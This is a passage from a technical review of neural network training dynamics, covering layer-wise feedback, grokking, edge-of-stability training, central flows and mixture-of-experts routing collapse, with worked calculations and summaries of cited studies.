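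There are fewer proofs for nonlinear networks. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), they cover two-layer networks with particular training data, and it is still an open problem whether deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyzes a solvable linear network and reports that the theory is difficult to extend to deep nonlinear ones, although the theory's main qualitative predictions held in experiments that violated its assumptions.

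### When the feedback disappears

Multiplying layers together doesn't always produce noticeable feedback. The equations for a and b keep the difference a² − b² at its starting value, C, throughout training. This makes a² + b² equal to √(C² + 4u²), so

du/dt = √(C² + 4u²)·(S − u).

With C = 0, this is the logistic equation. But if a starts at 10, b starts at 0, and the target is 1, then C is 100, and the square root rises only from 100 to 100.02 during training. So the product follows the same curve as a one-layer model, about a hundred times faster. Nearly all the learning happens in b, which rises to 0.1.

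Large weights can suppress the feedback even when the layers are balanced. Suppose the output is (ab − cd)·x, all four weights start at the same value w, and the target is 1. If w is 10, training changes each weight by only 0.25 per cent, because small changes to large weights are enough to reach the target. If w is 0.1, a and b grow tenfold and c and d shrink tenfold to reach the same output.

Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. A lazy network keeps the features it computed from its inputs at the start, while a rich one adapts them to the task. The earlier experiment with the output multiplied by 30 was an example of lazy training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) is also close to lazy. If so, feedback between layers may matter less in fine-tuning than in the original training.

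The feedback also depends on the optimiser. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, among others. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all its independent components have about the same size. In the two-weight model, this makes a and b each grow at a constant speed, however small the other is, so the feedback disappears. Starting near zero, ab then grows as t² and reaches its target S at t = √S. The weaker mode therefore finishes first, at t = 0.71 for S = 0.5 compared with t = 1 for S = 1.

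Learning in stages can be useful even though it is slower. Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks on 14 of the 49 possible pairings between seven types of input and seven types of output. Ordinary gradient descent on random batches and a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the network trained with gradient descent also gave correct answers on the other pairings. It had learned the simple rule that all the pairings shared, while the other network had memorised each pairing separately.

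### Evidence from nonlinear networks

In *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the mutual amplification of layers the dynamical feedback principle: the size of each layer governs how fast the others change. They urge researchers to study the effects of layered structure until its limits are clear, and only then turn to nonlinear operations. They argue that layered structure helps explain several phenomena in practical networks, but the evidence ranges from a numerical prediction to a loose analogy.

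The numerical prediction comes from *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* by Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024). They trained a two-layer nonlinear network on five skills. Each input had 32 random bits and a code indicating which skill to use. Each skill was a small version of the parity task mentioned earlier, using three of the bits, and the network had to discover which three. About 59 per cent of the examples used the first skill and about 4.5 per cent used the fifth.

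Their simple model has the five skills built in and gives each one its own product, a·b, so it does not have to find the relevant bits. To compensate, they slowed the model by a constant factor of 22, fitted to a network trained on a single skill. With the same factor, the model predicted when each of the five skills would start to appear in the larger experiment. The network took longer than the model to perfect each skill because different hidden units contributed at different speeds.

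This is a real test because the constant was set before the comparison. It probably helped that all five skills were equally hard, each involving three of 32 bits, since skills of different difficulty might well need different constants. The study made similar predictions for the amount of data and the number of hidden units, using constants of 800 examples and four hidden units per skill, again fitted to the single-skill network.

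A second test used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each skill appeared at a time inversely proportional to how common it was, as the model predicts. But a one-layer model with the same skills built in predicts this too, because more common skills get proportionally larger updates. The order and relative timing of the skills are therefore weak evidence for feedback between layers. The shape of the curves is better evidence, because the one-layer model can't reproduce the long wait followed by a rapid rise.

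In the same model, many sudden rises can add up to a smooth loss curve. If there are very many skills with the same pattern of frequencies, training ten times longer divides the total loss by about 2.4, with no visible jumps. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that a network lacks internal feedback loops.

The argument about neural collapse is much looser. In neural collapse, a trained classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same set of numbers for every image of a class, and the classes end up evenly spaced. An 18-layer network trained on ten types of image does this, although its last hidden layer could represent far more variety.

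Nam and colleagues informally derive feature collapse for a linear network. Small starting weights make the two layers balanced, and gradient descent keeps them balanced, just as it preserves a² − b². After training, the second layer needs only ten independent directions to produce ten labels. Because the layers are balanced, the first layer must also have ten, so the features collapse into ten dimensions.

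For a practical network this is an analogy, because the network's nonlinear operations break the derivation. The argument also depends on the balance between the layers, but not on how quickly they amplify each other. Nam and colleagues add that the same collapse can occur when the labels are random, so the collapse isn't evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

Their evidence on grokking is stronger because it includes interventions. Grokking is when a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones until much later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that such a network starts out lazy, meaning that it first fits the training examples as well as it can with its initial features, and only later learns features that work on new examples.

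If this is right, making the network less lazy should shorten the delay. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant and adjusted the learning rate so that the output initially changed at the same speed whatever the constant. As they lowered the constant, the delay shrank and eventually disappeared, both in a network that recognised handwritten digits and in a small transformer that did modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock.

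Nam and colleagues left the size of the starting weights unchanged, although earlier work had linked large starting weights to grokking. They also produced grokking without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a network whose weights grew overall. This counts against explanations in which the weights have to shrink. In a further test, they shortened or removed the delay in a four-layer digit classifier by enlarging the target or by shrinking the inputs, the starting weights or the output.

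The a·b model correctly predicts whether these changes lengthen or shorten the delay, but not how long it will last. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how much data or training a network needs before it generalises, and that the role of more complicated optimisers is poorly understood.

Later work supports the general picture but leaves some of its causes unsettled. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast lazy phase followed by a slow drift towards the rich solution, and notes that the transition tends to be later and less sharp without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes it as still unclear whether the size of the weights causes the delay.

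Nam and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks need nonlinear operations to perform well, and that some phenomena may be impossible to explain without them. But they argue that researchers have not yet found the limits of the simpler models, and point out that grokking once seemed to depend on the complexity of arithmetic tasks.

This is a good reason to try the simple model first, but not to expect it to succeed. Nam and colleagues chose phenomena that researchers already knew about and that layered structure seemed to explain, so we can't infer from their list how often the approach would fail on phenomena chosen in advance. The parity study partly avoids this problem because it tested its model on new curves, using a constant fitted elsewhere.

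### Why this loop isn't a search pathology

The a·b loop reinforces itself and lowers the loss. But sufficiently small noiseless gradient steps lower any smooth loss, including that of Tessellating Hills, so whether the loop is harmless depends on where it leads rather than just on whether the loss falls.

In the a·b model, both weights' growth rates contain the error, S − ab, as a factor. Growth therefore slows as the error shrinks, and if ab exceeded S, the factor would turn negative and bring ab back down. The feedback thus stops at the lowest possible loss. In Tessellating Hills, by contrast, the sideways push depends on the height of the hills, regardless of how much the ball could still lower the loss by going forward, and it carries the ball into a pit.

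In the a·b model, the worst outcome is that both weights shrink to zero and training stops at the saddle. This happens when S is positive and a and b start exactly equal and opposite. If their sizes differ even slightly, the product eventually grows to S. Deep linear networks also have no poor local minima, so positive feedback can delay their training but not trap it permanently.

A long enough delay can still matter when training time is limited. A mode that starts at 0.001 and has a target of 0.01 takes about 110 units of time to reach half its target. If training stops at t = 20, the mode will have grown only from 10 to 14 per cent of its target. However, leaving it out would add just 0.00005 to the loss, compared with 0.5 for a mode with a target of 1. The longest delays therefore affect the parts of the task that contribute least to the loss, although these may include a rare skill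 that people care about.

The feedback also stops when the training error is gone, whether or not the network has learned what people intended. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position revealed the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied mainly on the digit's shape and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, gradient descent relied on it and did worse. This isn't a search pathology, since relying on the pixel did lower the training loss, and the training data had made that shortcut the easiest way to lower it.

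## Can a small model predict a feedback loop in real training?

The layer models in the last section predict how fast a network learns. Another group of small models describes what happens when gradient descent takes steps slightly too long for the loss landscape. In real networks, a second effect stops the divergence that simple theory predicts, and researchers have tested their models of that effect in detail.

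### What a parabola predicts

Take the loss L(x) = ½Sx², a parabola with curvature S. Its slope at x is Sx, so one step with learning rate η moves x to

x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)·x.

If S is larger than 2/η, the multiplier 1 − ηS is below −1. Each step then jumps over the minimum and lands higher on the other side, where the slope is steeper and the next jump is longer.

With η = 0.02, the threshold is a curvature of 100. At a curvature of 90, the multiplier is −0.8, and x shrinks to about 1 per cent of its starting value in 20 steps. At 110, the multiplier is −1.2, and x grows to about 38 times its starting value in the same number of steps.

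A loss with many parameters curves by different amounts in different directions, and gradient descent becomes unstable first in the most curved direction. The curvature in that direction is called the sharpness. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The bowl in the first section has curvatures of 0.2 and 4, so gradient descent on it diverges at any learning rate above 0.5.

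A quadratic function approximates a network's loss well near any point. This suggests that training will fail if the sharpness rises above 2/η.

### What happens in networks

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness does rise to about 2/η, but training continues. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope from all the training examples and so has no sampling noise. The sharpness tended to keep rising while it was below 2/η, which they called progressive sharpening. It then hovered at or just above 2/η for most of the remaining training, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

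They trained eleven networks, some fully connected and some convolutional, on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also tested three larger image classifiers on the full collection, a transformer on Wikipedia text, deep linear networks and a small network on an artificial task. The sharpness rose to the threshold in every network.

In one image classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Keeping the learning rate low enough that sharpness never reached the threshold would have taken at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

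In another experiment, they cut the learning rate partway through training, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new threshold. Momentum also changes the threshold. With the common form of momentum at setting m, gradient descent on the parabola becomes unstable at a sharpness of (2 + 2m)/η, and the network's sharpness levelled off there at each setting they tried.

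A one-parameter model with nothing fitted to data thus predicts where the sharpness of a whole network will stop rising. But it also predicts that training will then diverge, which doesn't happen. Taken literally, the parabola would imply that gradient descent fails on ordinary networks at any reasonable learning rate. The divergence follows mathematically from the model, but the model leaves out the part of the loss landscape that stops it.

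### How the oscillation limits itself

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) identified the missing part as the third-order term of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. A parabola has no such term because its curvature is constant.

In a valley whose walls get steeper further along, a ball at a distance x from the valley floor is ½Sx² above it, where S measures how steep the walls are. Moving back to where the walls are less steep lowers the ball, so the slope pushes it towards the wider part of the valley. This push is proportional to x², so it has the same direction on both walls and doesn't cancel out when the ball jumps from one to the other.

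This gives a cycle with four stages:

1. Training moves the parameters along the valley, which lowers the loss but makes the walls steeper.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the jumps between the walls grow.
3. Large jumps push the parameters back towards less steep walls, so the sharpness falls.
4. Below 2/η the jumps shrink, the push fades, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

The jumps grow through positive feedback, but this growth is part of a larger negative feedback loop, in which a change causes effects that counteract it.

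Damian and colleagues reduced the cycle to two quantities. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Then, approximately,

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)·xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η·(α − ½βxₜ²).

The first equation is the parabola's rule with a curvature of 2/η + y. In the second equation, α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. The two effects balance when y is zero and the size of x is √(2α/β).

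For example, with η = 0.02, α = 5, β = 1,000 and a starting point of x = 0.01 and a sharpness of exactly 100, the sharpness at first rises by about 0.1 per step. It peaks at about 104 near step 50, by which time the oscillation has grown tenfold. The oscillation keeps growing while the sharpness is above 100, and reaches about 0.27. The larger oscillation brings the sharpness back below 100 by step 67 and down to about 95 near step 80. Damian and colleagues compare this to the cycles of predators and prey, where the predators are most numerous after the prey have started to decline.

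By a hand calculation, with β = 1 these equations are exactly gradient descent on the handwritten loss

L(x, y) = −αy + ½(2/η + y)·x².

As in Tessellating Hills, the main slope has no bottom and one parameter multiplies the effect of another. In this function, however, the oscillation pushes the ball towards gentler walls instead of taller hills. The two functions are equally artificial, and whether the runaway continues depends on which way the extra term pushes the ball.

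In the two-parameter version, gradient descent makes no lasting progress. The loss could fall forever as y increases, but y can't stay above zero for long, because the oscillation would grow and push it back. A network does make progress, because it has many other directions in which it can lower the loss without raising the sharpness. Damian and colleagues showed that training approximately follows the path that gradient descent would take if it had to keep the sharpness at or below 2/η. Someone who studied only the two-parameter loss would have wrongly expected the network to stall too.

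### Four weights multiplied together

The reduced equations describe what happens near the threshold but don't specify a network. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, studied one with only four weights:

L = ½(1 − xyzw)².

If x = z and y = w at the start, each pair stays equal, so we only need to follow x and y. Every point with xy = 1 is then a minimum with zero loss. The sharpness at these minima is 2(x² + y²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent can't settle at a minimum sharper than 200. This limit doesn't explain why it should end up just below 200 when much flatter minima are available.

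To explain this, Zhu and colleagues followed two quantities: a, which measures how far the weights are on the sharp side of the threshold, and b = xy − 1, the oscillating error. Over two steps, these change approximately as follows, where κ = √η:

a → a − 4κ³b²

b → b + 8κab − 16b³.

While a is positive, the term 8κab makes the oscillation grow, but the term −16b³ stops the growth once b² is about κa/2. The oscillation also reduces a. As a falls towards zero, the sustainable size of the oscillation falls too, and the weights come to rest just below the threshold. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for small enough learning rates, a region of starting points leads to a final sharpness between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η.

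A product of only two weights has no b³ term, so the oscillation keeps growing until a reaches zero. It is still large then, and it carries the weights well past the threshold to a much flatter minimum. The a·b model from the last section is therefore too simple here, although it worked well for learning curves. Zhu and colleagues saw the same contrast in small networks trained on artificial data. The sharpness ended very close to the threshold in a five-layer network but far below it in a two-layer linear network.

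They also trained a five-layer network on 50 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Its final sharpness was 199.97, just below the threshold of 200. Near the end of training, its path closely followed a parabola, as in the four-weight model. This is suggestive, but they fitted the parabola after seeing the path, and 50 images is a very small dataset.

The proof also requires a learning rate below about one eight-millionth, although simulations behaved similarly at 0.2. It covers only runs that start with sharpness above the threshold, after which the sharpness falls. So this model explains why training stops near the edge, but not why networks that start far below it get there.

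### Predicting the path of a real network

Damian and colleagues tested their equations on a fully connected network and a convolutional network, both trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer transformer trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. They used a fuller version of the equations, in which α and β change during training and have to be computed from the network. The predictions closely matched each network's loss, sharpness and distance from the constrained path.

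The theory allows for only one unstable direction, but in practice several directions usually reach the threshold one after another. The motion then becomes much more complicated and often chaotic. Some runs, especially those with logistic loss, also violated the theory's assumption about the fourth derivative of the loss, and describing them required more general equations.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided much of this difficulty by predicting only the average path. With one unstable direction, they describe it by

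dw/dt = −η·[∇L(w) + ½σ²·∇S(w)],

where w stands for all the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and ∇S is the slope of the sharpness. The number σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, and that value is 2α/β, the same balance as in the two-quantity model. They call the resulting smooth path a central flow, and extended it to any number of unstable directions.

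The flow also predicts the loss curve. An oscillation across a valley with curvature 2/η raises the average loss by σ²/η, so the average loss during training should equal the loss along the smooth path plus σ²/η. The loss along the smooth path never rises, so the flow accounts for the jagged but falling loss curves that the 2021 experiments found.

To test the theory, they ran real training and its central flow from the same starting weights on six types of network. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer classified CIFAR-10 images. An LSTM, a transformer and Mamba (a more recent sequence model) sorted sequences. They tried two loss functions and three optimisers: plain gradient descent, RMSProp, which adjusts each parameter's step size according to its recent slopes, and a simpler version of RMSProp with one step size for all parameters.

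The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights and predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues ran the usual smooth approximation to gradient descent, which ignores the oscillations. It matched training well until the sharpness reached the threshold, then followed a different path. They report the error as a distance between weights over the course of each run, so there is no single figure for the theory's accuracy.

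To find out how the feedback affects training, they also removed only the push towards lower sharpness from the flow for RMSProp. The altered flow moved into sharper regions, where it had to take smaller steps, and in the long run it reduced the loss more slowly. With plain gradient descent, staying below the threshold slows the fall of the loss at any given moment but allows larger steps. The loop diverts training from the steepest path but doesn't stop it from reducing the loss, so it is not a search pathology.

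The predictions get worse in several situations:

- At larger learning rates the real path moves away from the flow, and very large ones sometimes make training diverge when the flow does not.
- Networks with sharp corners in their functions, such as the common ReLU unit, fit less well than smooth ones.
- Large spikes during training can throw the prediction off.
- The flow is usually less accurate for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and language modelling, than for squared error.

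The theory in this form also doesn't cover momentum or training on random batches. Calculating the flow takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks on small datasets. They expect the theory to hold for larger ones, because the edge of stability looks much the same at different scales, but they couldn't check this directly.

The original derivation of the central flow was informal, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) later derived it as a formal limit of gradient descent. *Edge Flow* (2026) lets the size of the oscillation lag behind the sharpness, so it reproduces the overshoot that occurs when training first reaches the threshold. The central flow leaves out this overshoot by design. *Rod Flow* (2026) proposes another smooth model, which follows gradient descent more closely than the central flow does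 on a simple two-parameter loss.

To run a central flow, researchers must repeatedly compute the slopes of the loss and the sharpness for the actual network, so it is not a toy model in the way that Tessellating Hills is. The small models supplied only the mechanism. Using values from the real network is probably why the predictions are so good, but it also means that nobody can work out from the four-weight example alone how a vision transformer will train.

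### Random batches and language models

Almost all practical training uses random batches, and the 2021 study found that sharpness then doesn't always settle at a fixed value. Smaller batches and larger learning rates tend to keep it lower. The threshold changes because the curvature differs from batch to batch, which can make the oscillation grow even when the average curvature is below 2/η.

*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) tests for an edge of stability in noisy training by restarting runs from saved checkpoints with a small change that should make them less stable. Near the edge, such a change causes a temporary spike in the loss, whereas a stabilising change doesn't. This test and measurements of curvature on individual batches indicate that training with both momentum and random batches also takes place at an edge, whose position depends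 on the batch size.

The largest test on language models is *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. The optimiser was AdamW, which combines momentum, adaptive step sizes and weight decay.

At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated further training at a range of learning rates. If the simulation starts to diverge at about the real run's learning rate, the run is at the edge of stability. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

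The loss of a language model curves downwards in some directions. A quadratic approximation decreases without limit in those directions, so the simulation diverges at every learning rate. Cai and colleagues added just enough upward curvature to cancel the downward curvature before looking for the edge. The downward curvature was usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature.

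The edge of stability appeared in many runs, but not all. It was less common at a batch size of 256 than at 512 or 1,024, and it disappeared at small enough batch sizes. Training also left the edge when the learning rate dropped. It sometimes returned after a moderate drop, as in the 2021 experiment, but after a large drop it did not return before the run ended.

Training could also go well beyond the threshold. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the simulation diverged at about a tenth of the rate in use. The real runs continued but ended with a higher loss. So negative feedback doesn't always hold training at the threshold, and a run that doesn't diverge may still be training poorly.

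Cai and colleagues provide good evidence that the edge exists in language models of this size, but they did not test what keeps training there. They could locate the threshold with their simulations, which use a quadratic approximation, but this approximation omits the third-order term that lowers the sharpness. The detailed tests of that effect come from much smaller networks trained without sampling noise.

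### Why does the sharpness rise?

This depends on α being positive, meaning that moving in the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness. Damian and colleagues assumed that α is positive, and the central flow takes α from measurements of the network. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues wrote, "We do not know why progressive sharpening occurs", and three years later the central flows paper still described it as unexplained.

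Researchers know more about when sharpness rises. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), it rises more with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches. The 2021 study found that it rises less in very wide networks and on easy tasks. In infinitely wide networks with lazy training, it doesn't rise at all.

Multiplying layers together probably accounts for part of the rise in sharpness. By a hand calculation, a product of two equal weights with a target of 1 has a sharpness of about 1 when the weights are near zero and 2 when training is complete. With four weights, sharpness rises from nearly 0 to 4. This agrees with the finding that deeper networks sharpen more, but both increases are far smaller than the rise from 6 to over 2,000.

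Other small models produce the rise in sharpness in different ways. In *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025), the input has a small useful feature and a large irrelevant one. To use the small feature, the model has to increase its weights. This also amplifies the irrelevant feature, which makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in the weights. In this model the sharpness repeatedly rises, overshoots and falls back, without the rise being assumed.

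*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that sharpness rises in a tiny classifier from certain starting points. It rises because some of the classifier's confident outputs move towards zero, where the loss function curves most. In the two-feature model, the cause is growing weights. Both causes could operate in the same network, so a proof that sharpness rises in one small model doesn't identify the cause in a large one.

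*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a more general condition. It treats the sharpness at which a model would stabilise as a property of the model. It finds that progressive sharpening happens only if this value is higher than the initial sharpness and the learning rate is low enough for sharpness to increase. This helps explain why only some networks sharpen, but it doesn't explain what determines the final value.

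Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which they compare to the laws of Kepler and Hooke. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. Similarly, researchers can predict the level at which sharpness will stop rising, but they don't yet know what makes it rise.

There is also a gap on the other side of the loop, between sharpness and what a network learns. The central flow treats the loss as a black box, so it doesn't show which skills or examples a limit on sharpness affects. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) begins to address this by reporting that the limit affects some training examples more than others. The average loss could therefore fall smoothly even if the effects within the network's task are uneven.

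## Do parts of real networks reinforce themselves at the expense of others?

Unlike the feedback loop at the edge of stability, the one in Tessellating Hills doesn't limit itself. Its patterns compete, the leading ones grow because they are already large, and the search ends with a worse loss than it could have reached. Four effects in real networks look somewhat like this, and the table gives a short answer for each.

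| Effect | Do patterns compete? | Does the winner harm the training objective? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of expert routing | Yes | Sometimes | Often, unless something balances the load |
| Gradient starvation | Yes | Hardly, the harm is on new data | Yes |
| Ray interference and entropy collapse | Yes | It can delay or limit the reward | For a long time |
| Induction-head formation | Mostly no, the parts help each other | No | Yes, usefully |

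Expert routing is the closest match. But no study appears to have found the Tessellating Hills mechanism itself in a deep network.

### Why do a few experts get most of the work?

Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, so the model can have many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token.

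*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes a router that tended to settle on the same few experts. Those experts got more training, so they improved faster, and the router chose them even more.

They measured the effect of uneven use in a language model with 256 experts, four of them active per word. Without any correction, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity on test data was 39.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. With a penalty on uneven use, the busiest expert had 1.14 times the average load and perplexity fell to 35.6. A balanced model with 32 experts reached 39.7, so the unbalanced model gained nothing from having eight times as many experts.

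*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) traced the loop to the gradients. The router has a list of weights for each expert, and the expert's score is high when the token's internal representation points in the same direction as that list. If the router picks an expert, training on the token moves both the expert's input weights and its list in the router along the same direction. Under the ordinary language loss, experts that the router doesn't pick learn nothing from that token.

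In three released models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3, experts with higher router scores also responded more strongly to the token, as expected from this shared history. But being chosen can also make an expert less likely to be chosen again, because when using it raises the loss, the update moves its router weights away from the token.

### What do small models of routing predict?

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduced the loop to two experts and one equation:

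dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γy + h.

Here y is the difference between the experts' scores, a is how strongly being chosen reinforces an expert, and γ is the rate at which scores fade. T controls how evenly the router spreads its choices, and h is any outside advantage for one expert.

If neither expert has an outside advantage, the two share the work equally as long as a is below 2γT. Above that threshold, equal sharing is unstable and one expert takes over. With γ = T = 1, the threshold is 2, and the winner ends up with about 93 per cent of the tokens at a = 3 and about 98 per cent at a = 4. The takeover is also hard to reverse. A tiny random difference is enough to decide the winner, but at a = 4 the losing expert then needs an outside advantage of more than about 1.07 to take the lead.

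Kiselev's model resembles Tessellating Hills more than any of the earlier small models do, and it has the same weakness. Kiselev assumes that choosing an expert raises its score whether or not the choice lowered the loss, much as DaemonicSigil assumed that the hills grow.

Kiselev also trained small networks with two experts on handwritten digits. A bias towards one expert made the load more uneven and lowered accuracy, but a balancing penalty prevented most of the damage. However, Kiselev introduced the bias deliberately, so this doesn't show that the loop would start by itself. The collapse also hardly mattered unless the experts were very small, because one larger expert could do the whole task.

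A different small model gives the opposite result. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) treats tokens choosing experts like drivers choosing roads. Each expert has a fixed quality and a penalty that rises with its load. This model has a single equilibrium, in which every expert receives some tokens. The results differ because use makes an expert less attractive in this model and more attractive in the other. Neither model can show which effect is stronger in a real network.

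In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) study a simplified model in which the experts learn as well, all towards one common target. Routing can concentrate on a few experts for a long time. In the long run, however, no expert's probability falls to zero and the error disappears completely, so the concentration does not permanently raise the loss.

Recovery can be very slow, though. For two experts, the probability p of choosing the neglected one follows

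dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²·Δ,

where Δ measures how much better that expert would be for the loss. The square appears because a small p weakens the gradient on the router's scores and also weakens the effect of changing those scores. If Δ stays at 1, getting from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes about 54 units of time. Starting from 0.1 per cent, it takes about 506. A neglected expert can thus be clearly the better choice and still stay neglected until training ends.

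Xu and colleagues then suppressed experts in a six-layer transformer that had no balancing penalty. The experts started with average probabilities between 0.5 and 4 per cent, and the researchers measured how long they took to get back to 5 per cent. The average was about 796 steps, counting experts that hadn't recovered by the end as 1,024. When the researchers removed part of the gradient that favoured the suppressed expert, recovery took about 44 steps longer.

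Ordinary training can therefore reduce the concentration as well as increase it. The test was rather favourable to recovery, because each of these experts had an average probability of at least 5 per cent before suppression. An expert that never learned anything useful might not recover.

### How much does routing collapse cost today?

The best recent comparison shows much less harm than the one from 2017. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained small language models with and without balancing, and switched the training data to computer code halfway through.

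The largest setup had 64 experts per layer, with eight active per token, so no expert could receive more than eight times its fair share of tokens. Without balancing, the busiest expert received just over seven times its share on average. Between 16 and 24 per cent of the experts were practically dead, receiving less than 1 per cent of a fair share. Yet perplexity was within about 0.02 of that of the balanced models. In one setting, it was 3.23, compared with 3.21 to 3.24 for the balanced models.

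The unbalanced models' loss was worse by less than 0.01, whereas the gap in 2017 was about 0.11. The smaller figure is uncertain because Hou and Yurtsever ran each unbalanced model only once. The studies also differ in their data, architecture and share of experts active at a time, so it is hard to say why the gap shrank. The remaining experts may have had enough capacity for the newer task.

Their charts also suggest that the dominant experts can be replaced. In a model without balancing, some experts were overloaded and others idle both before and after the data changed, but they were mostly not the same experts. In Tessellating Hills, by contrast, the winning combination of splotches keeps the ball where it is.

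Balancing is nevertheless standard in large models. One method adds a penalty to the loss when experts are used unevenly. Another, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), instead gives each expert a bias that affects only whether the router selects it. After each step, the bias rises slightly if the expert received too few tokens and falls slightly if it received too many. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, this gave better balance and performance than the penalty.

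Hou and Yurtsever explain the difference with control theory. The penalty responds only to the current imbalance, so some imbalance must remain for it to have an effect. The bias accumulates past imbalances, so it keeps growing until the neglected expert gets work again. They proposed making each change to the bias proportional to the size of the imbalance. With 64 experts, this reduced the busiest expert's load to about 1.4 to 1.5 times its fair share, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for the original bias rule and 2.3 to 2.5 for the penalty.

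*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses the bias method along with a slight penalty on imbalance within each text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that uses both methods, but warns that routing can still become unstable late in large training runs. The model's developers made the bias updates adaptive after the early part of training. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), however, the bias method made the load much more uneven as the number of experts grew.

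The popularity of balancing isn't strong evidence that collapse raises the loss. Developers spread the experts over many chips, and an overloaded expert makes the other chips wait. They would want to balance the load even if doing so didn't affect the loss.

Balancing can also do harm. When Hou and Yurtsever continued training a released model on code, the bias methods kept the load even but made the model forget more than it did without balancing. In one setting, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.55 to 0.46 with the bias methods and to 0.50 without balancing. They suspect that balancing sends code to experts in other subjects, which overwrites what those experts had learned.

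Self-reinforcement does not always return when the balancing penalty is removed. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a model trained with such a penalty during its main training. After 1 per cent of that training, up to about 60 per cent of the router's choices matched its final ones. Fine-tuning without the penalty left the load across experts about as even as before, and the average test score was 54.0, compared with 52.8 when the penalty was kept. Routing choices can therefore persist for a long time without being a trap.

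Experts in a routed network thus do compete and grow through use, and at least one experiment found a clearly higher loss. Whether one expert's dominance harms the network depends on how much the network needed the others.

### Can one feature starve another?

Gradient starvation is competition between features, the properties of the input that a network uses to make predictions. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) described it in *Gradient Starvation*. Once a network can classify its training examples with one feature, it has little error left, so there is hardly any gradient for learning other features.

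A hand calculation with two features shows how strong the effect can be. Let a classifier's output be z = 3w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of a strong and a weak feature, and both start at zero. A larger z means more confidence in the correct answer. The usual classification loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and gradient descent gives

dw₁/dt = 3/(1 + eᶻ),

dw₂/dt = 1/(1 + eᶻ).

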